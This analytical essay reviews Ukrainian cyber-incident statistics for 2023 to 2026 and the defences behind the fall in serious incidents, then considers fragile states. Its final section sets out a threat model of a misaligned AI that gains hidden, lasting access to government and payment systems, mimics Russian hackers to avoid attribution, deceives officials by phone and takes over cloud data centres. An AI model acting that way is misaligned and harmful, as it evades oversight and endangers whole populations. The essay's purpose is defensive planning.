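CERT-UA, Ukraine's national computer emergency response team, handled 2,541 incidents in 2023 and 4,315 in 2024, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s State Special Communications Service reports decrease in critical-level cyberattacks by Russia* (2025). The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Experience is Changing Global Cybersecurity* (2026) puts the 2025 total at over 5,900, an increase of 37%. In the first half of 2026, CERT-UA handled 3,309 incidents, 9.6% more than in the same months of 2025, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *На 10% зросла кількість опрацьованих CERT-UA кіберінцидентів в першому півріччі* (2026).

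Serious incidents went the other way. The fall from 59 to 12 covers the two highest levels of severity, "critical" and "high", and means that their share of all incidents dropped from about 1.4% to 0.2%. SSSCIP's *Cyber Threats* breaks down the figures for 2025:

| Severity | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1 | 0 |
| High | 6 | 5 |
| Medium | 2,944 | 2,895 |
| Low | 67 | 9 |
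| Total | 3,018 | 2,909 |

UNN's *No critical cyber incidents recorded in Ukraine by the end of 2025* (2026) reported that low-level incidents fell by 87% between the first and second halves of 2025. That was a drop from 67 incidents to 9, out of roughly 3,000 in each half-year, so it is consistent with the 37% rise in total incidents from 2024 to 2025. CERT-UA handled 1,739 incidents in the first half of 2024, which leaves 2,576 for the second half. Both halves of 2025 therefore had more incidents than either half of 2024, although the total fell slightly from the first half of 2025 to the second.

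The fall in low-level incidents may not mean anything. CERT-UA rated more than 99% of incidents in the second half of 2025 as medium, so a small change in how staff classify minor cases could explain the whole drop.

The Security Service, Ukraine's counterintelligence agency, publishes very different figures. The official review credits it with stopping 3,010 "critical" cyber incidents and attacks in 2025, a year in which CERT-UA recorded one critical incident. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU neutralised over 16,000 russian cyberattacks and cyber incidents since war started* (2026) gives a total of more than 16,000 since February 2022. The Security Service counts attacks that it stopped, including some that did no damage, such as a three-hour attempt to overload a television channel's website, which stayed online throughout. CERT-UA sorts the incidents it handles by severity. Adding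 the two counts together would probably count some attacks twice.

Most of CERT-UA's incidents are also far from disastrous. An infected email that reaches a clerk counts as an incident even if he deletes it. UNN's *Hackers’ cyberattacks on Ukrainians have focused on four areas* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, 33% of incidents involved distributing malicious software and 31% involved deceiving people. Infected systems made up 15%, and systems that attackers had broken into made up only 4.5%.

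This helps explain how the total could rise while serious incidents became rarer. Attackers may have sent more emails, which AI makes easier to write, and defenders may have noticed a larger share of them. Early detection also lowers the severity of incidents. CERT-UA can record an intrusion as a medium incident if a sensor reveals it on the first computer, but the same intrusion becomes critical if nobody notices it until the intruder has wiped a thousand servers.

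Reporting rules could push the total up further. A law passed in March 2025 requires the owners of government and other essential systems to report every incident. Officials also added 2,046 sites to the national register of critical infrastructure that year, bringing it to more than 4,600. Many of the detailed rules took effect only at the end of 2025, so they may explain more of the rise in 2026 than of the earlier rise.

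RIA's *War in Ukraine's cyberspace*, an outside assessment, supports the claim that 2025 was a better year, calling it the first of the full-scale war without a cyberattack that had a major impact on society. That depends partly on what counts as major, because the railway attack caused long queues for several days. The official review also describes an attack on a bank that permanently destroyed data and damaged every backup, although it had little effect on the wider banking system.

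### How the defence improved

Ukraine had eight years of practice defending against cyberattacks before the full-scale invasion. After NotPetya and the attacks on its power grid, it passed a cyber security law, set up a centre to coordinate its agencies, and adopted a national strategy in 2021. It also learned which groups were attacking it and how they worked. A country that suffers its first serious cyberattack in the same week as an invasion has none of this preparation.

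The government then built a system for monitoring many networks from one place. Specialists place sensors inside an organisation's network, which send signs of suspicious activity in real time to a central office, where staff monitor the data day and night (State Cyber Protection Centre, *The Cyber Incident Response Operations Centre has published its annual report*, 2026). By the end of 2025 there were 93 sensors, according to the official review, and software on about 46,500 computers and servers sent in further data.

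Central monitoring still needs people to decide which alarms matter. The State Cyber Protection Centre's *Vulnerability Detection and Cyber Incident/Cyber Attack Response System* reports that analysts reviewed 17,300 security events in 2025 and identified 730 incidents. The Security Service's own system recorded nearly 290 billion events that year, or about 9,000 a second, almost all of which software can discard.

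Monitoring many organisations together also means that one discovery can protect others. Potii says that in February 2025 his agency detected a Sandworm attack that began with infected emails. When the agency analysed it, it found similar activity against more than 20 logistics companies and 25 developers of industrial control systems, and he says it prevented the attack from succeeding. None of those companies could easily have identified the larger campaign alone.

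In another case described by SSSCIP, investigators removed intruders from an important facility, changed its passwords, and then kept watching for anyone who tried the old ones. The attempts came from internet addresses inside Ukraine, belonging to poorly protected network devices that Sandworm was using to hide the origin of its attacks. By monitoring traffic through these devices, the investigators could find other infected equipment and possible future victims. A government would have to do similar work to find an AI that had spread across many machines, and this requires skilled people who keep looking after the first repair.

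Moving data abroad protected it from missiles as well as hackers. Until February 2022, Ukrainian law kept most government data inside the country. Parliament changed the law about a week before the invasion, and ministries, universities and banks then copied more than ten million gigabytes to Amazon's data centres. Microsoft also provided cloud services. Russia fired a missile at a government data centre early in the war, but officials were already moving their services to machines in countries Russia was unlikely to bomb.

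Foreign governments and companies helped in other ways. American military specialists searched Ukrainian networks for intruders in the weeks before the invasion, and security companies warned of destructive software as they found it. SpaceX's Starlink terminals gave the army and many civilians another way to get online. The Tallinn Mechanism, through which foreign governments support Ukraine's civilian cyber defence, raised more than €61 million in 2025, or roughly €2 for each person in government-held Ukraine. This was only part of the foreign help.

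Ukraine also had people who could use the help. Before the full-scale war it had nearly 300,000 IT workers, many of whom served foreign customers. Some joined the army or worked on its cyber defence. According to the official review, 3,541 people completed courses in cyber security at colleges and universities. Even so, public bodies are short of specialists because private companies pay better, and experienced staff keep leaving.

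Preparing for failure mattered as well. Ukrainian agencies take part in exercises with NATO countries, and the railway had a standby system that it could bring online before it finished repairs. The bank that lost its data had backups too, but the attackers could reach them. SSSCIP also warns that hackers return to systems they have already broken into, and sometimes get back in because nobody fixed the original weakness.

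No study has separated the effects of these measures. Foreign clouds and outside experts were already in place when hackers shut down Kyivstar in 2023, so they were not enough by themselves to prevent a major attack. The number of serious incidents fell as central monitoring expanded, so monitoring may have helped, but Ukraine was also changing its laws, training staff and receiving aid at the same time.

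### More digital services at the same time

Ukraine's cyber defence improved while the country was moving more government services online. Diia, a government app and website launched in 2020, now offers more than 150 services and has 22.7 million users, according to the official review. People use it for official business such as carrying identity documents and applying for benefits. If a country's risk depended only on how much an attacker could reach, this expansion should have made Ukraine less safe.

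In the L, D, R model, Ukraine gave attackers more usable levers (L) but may have more than compensated by improving detection (D) and removal (R). The official figures can't be used to set the model's values, because they count serious incidents and don't measure the chance that a foothold lasts. They do suggest that a country can become harder to damage while it digitizes, if it spends enough on defence.

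Digitization still increased the harm a failure could do. The 2015 attack cut off 225,000 electricity customers, while the attack on Kyivstar affected about a hundred times as many people. The two services aren't equivalent, but a great deal can depend on one company in a country where nearly everyone has a phone. Even if such attacks are rare, one on Diia or the mobile network could do more harm than several on less connected offices.

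Paper and manual controls were useful in Ukraine because people could return to digital systems afterwards. The railway sold paper tickets while engineers restored the online service, and local crews restored electricity manually while specialists worked on the control rooms. Ukraine had both manual fallbacks and cyber resilience. A state that had never digitized would have avoided some of these failures, but it would have lacked services that millions of Ukrainians used during the war, many of them after fleeing their homes.

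### Other reasons for the fall

Russia may have caused fewer serious incidents because its aim changed from destruction to espionage. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine says that Russian hackers made this shift in 2025 and that large destructive attacks were infrequent. Hackers who want to read an army's messages for a year do best if they break nothing, so the official count of serious incidents could fall while Ukraine's position got worse.

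Potii, however, says that the number of destructive attacks did not fall in 2025, but that defenders stopped many of them early enough that the public didn't notice. Both accounts could be true if Russia made many small destructive attempts and few large ones. But they explain the quiet year differently, and the published totals don't show how much of the quiet was Russia's choice.

Microsoft's rankings make it unlikely that Russia lost interest. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is third in world for cyberattacks after US and Israel*, reports that Microsoft's 2026 assessment again places Ukraine among the most heavily attacked countries. РБК-Україна's *Атаки на ТЦК, енергетику та iPhone* (2026) summarises a CERT-UA report on Sandworm's attempts to break into energy, water and gas facilities in the first half of 2026. Russia evidently still wants to do damage through networks, even if spying has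 become more important.

Russia can also destroy a power station with missiles, which takes less preparation than a cyberattack and usually does more lasting damage. According to the official review, Russia has coordinated missile strikes on the energy system with cyberattacks and disinformation since autumn 2025. Hackers may have caused few power cuts partly because Russia caused so many by bombing.

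Luck could explain one year without a major attack. If only Viasat, Kyivstar and the registers count as major, there was roughly one such attack a year from 2022 to 2024. If attacks came at random at that rate, about 37% of years would have none even if the defences never improved. RIA also warns against drawing far-reaching conclusions from one good year, because serious attacks take a long time to prepare and are well hidden. The fall from 59 serious incidents to 12 is much too large for luck to be a good explanation, but a change in how officials rated severity could explain some of it.

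The figures come from agencies that have a reason to show progress. Ukraine needs foreign governments to believe that their money is helping, and Italy's foreign ministry supported the official review through the Tallinn Mechanism. The review also measures the government's success by how much of its own strategy it has completed. According to the review, that share rose from 32% in 2022 to 86% by the end of 2025, but it counts completed tasks and doesn't show whether they stopped hackers.

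On the other hand, the review reports failures. It says that 38% of the strategy's tasks were late, that some industrial systems still run Windows XP, and that some private companies avoid being listed as critical infrastructure because of the extra rules. It also says that most Ukrainian organisations either don't measure their losses from cyberattacks or don't publish them. An agency that only wanted to impress donors would probably leave much of this out.

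The counts have gaps too. SSSCIP warns that the figures for the armed forces are misleading because military units deal with many incidents themselves. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Державний центр кіберзахисту в першому півріччі опрацював 248 кіберінцидентів* (2026) reports that the central monitoring office handled 248 incidents in the first half of 2026, down from an average of 365 per half-year in 2025. CERT-UA's total, however, rose over the same period. The two offices count different things, so neither number alone shows how often attackers got in.

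Large outages are harder to hide than small break-ins. If 24 million people lost phone service again, subscribers, journalists and foreign companies would know within minutes. The absence of another failure like Kyivstar's is therefore stronger evidence than the exact number of incidents. But it doesn't rule out hidden break-ins, since hackers were already inside Kyivstar in the autumn of 2023, when the company would have looked healthy.

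The evidence makes it likely that Ukraine became better at preventing and containing disruptive attacks, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that fewer intruders were hiding in its systems. SSSCIP reports that in the second half of 2025 attackers moved away from stealing data and leaving immediately, and put more effort into keeping access. Ukraine's record is therefore less reassuring for a country worried that an AI could gain lasting access to its systems.

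### Would this work in a collapsed state?

Ukraine kept essential digital services running against one of the world's most experienced groups of state hackers, even though it had lost territory, power stations and skilled workers, and millions of its people had fled abroad. This shows that war damage doesn't always make a country an easy target. War may still usually make countries more vulnerable, and Sudan is a better example of that than Ukraine.

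Ukraine kept a government that could act. Ministers stayed in Kyiv, officials received their salaries, and agencies could install sensors in other public bodies and order them to fix security holes. South Sudan's government could not count on this. In Libya, where more people are online, a central monitoring office might serve only one of the rival administrations, and the other would have good reason to refuse its sensors.

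Differences within Ukraine also fit the view that weak institutions add to the risk, even in a country whose defence is good overall. According to the official review, regional bodies have much poorer equipment and fewer specialists than central ones, which leaves weak points that attackers can use to get in. Attacks on the regions have increased, especially near the front. In the first half of 2026, local authorities accounted for 37% of CERT-UA's incidents and central government for 22%, though local offices are more numerous, so these shares don't prove that each one is easier to attack.

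Regional officials may also be less aware of the danger. In a survey of 317 specialists and officials, regional authorities rated the effects of cyberattacks much lower than other respondents did. They might have suffered less, but the review's explanation is that they underestimate the risk. If officials underestimate it in a country Russia has been attacking for more than ten years, a district office in South Sudan is unlikely to do better without help.

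Some of Ukraine's measures would be fairly easy to copy. The State Cyber Protection Centre says most techniques attackers use to get in fail if people use accounts without administrator rights and computers have basic security settings. A small ministry could do this with one competent technician. It could also keep a copy of its payroll and land records in another country, on equipment that nobody in the ministry can alter from an ordinary computer.

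Staffing a basic version might be harder than funding it. Matching the Tallinn Mechanism's 2025 budget of €2 per person would take about €25 million a year in a country the size of South Sudan, which is a lot for its government but modest for a group of foreign donors. It would be much harder to find people who understand the alarms, speak local officials' language and can travel safely to the affected building.

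Foreign governments would also have to want to help. Russia's invasion threatened the rest of Europe, so Ukraine's neighbours could see a direct benefit in protecting its networks. A civil war in Africa rarely gets as much attention. Donors might take more interest if they believed an AI was using a fragile state as a base, but by then the state would have missed the chance to spend years training staff and learning from smaller attacks, as Ukraine did.

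Dependence on donors has drawbacks even in Ukraine. According to the official review, many donors prefer to pay companies and specialists from their own countries, which slows the growth of Ukraine's own industry. The review also lists reliance on a few foreign suppliers as a risk. In a weaker state, foreign contractors might build a system that worked well until their contract ended, leaving local staff with another network to defend.

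The most useful lesson for a fragile state may be to start early. Ukraine built much of its cyber defence before 2022 and improved it during the war. A country that still has a functioning government, even a poor one, could set up backups, basic security settings and a small response team before it puts more services online. A country whose government has already collapsed would first need someone with enough authority to order an office to disconnect a server.

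### How an AI would differ from Russia

When a power company has an outage, Ukrainian investigators look for Russia's Sandworm and other groups whose habits they have studied for years. Even so, the central monitoring office linked only 339 of its 730 incidents in 2025 (46%) to known groups. A newly misaligned AI would have no past attacks for investigators to compare against, and if it copied Sandworm's methods, they might blame Russia and stop looking.

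The attacks that Ukraine has learned to resist also reflect Russia's aim of weakening an enemy during a war. Switching off phones or deleting land records can help with that. An AI that wanted control might keep the phones working because it needed them. It would have more use for hidden access to a payment system or a ministry, like the access hackers had to Kyivstar before they revealed themselves. Ukraine's success at restoring broken services is therefore little evidence of how it would deal with an AI that left them working.

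Russian hackers already use AI, but people still direct most of the work. The official review describes a Russian military group's use of LameHug, a program that gets malicious commands from a language model during an attack. According to the review, AI helps less skilled attackers do more and gives attackers an advantage, because defenders have mostly used it for routine tasks. An AI that planned whole attacks by itself could do much more, especially if it could work continuously and needed no salary.

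An AI attacker might differ most from Russian hackers in its ability to deceive people. SSSCIP reports that Russian groups now telephone some of their targets from Ukrainian numbers, speak fluent Ukrainian and show that they know about the person's work. They send an infected file only after gaining some trust. This is slow, and only so many Russian officers can do it convincingly. An AI that spoke Ukrainian well would not have this limit. Training people to distrust strange emails, which has helped in Ukraine, would be less useful against a caller who sounded like a colleague.

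An AI would lack some of Russia's advantages. It would have no missiles unless it seized some, and no army to exploit the confusion after a cyberattack. It also couldn't count on a state to protect its servers. If defenders found a copy of it in a rented data centre, they could ask the owner to shut it down, whereas Moscow won't arrest Sandworm's officers at Ukraine's request. These limits would matter less if the AI controlled a government.

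Ukraine would also be less certain of foreign help. Most of its allies were at peace while they sent equipment, shared intelligence and stored Ukrainian data, and Amazon's data centres in western Europe were safe. An AI might attack the allies too, and try to take over the same data centres. Storing a copy of the land register in Ireland protects it from a missile aimed at Kyiv, but not from an AI that has got into the cloud company's systems.
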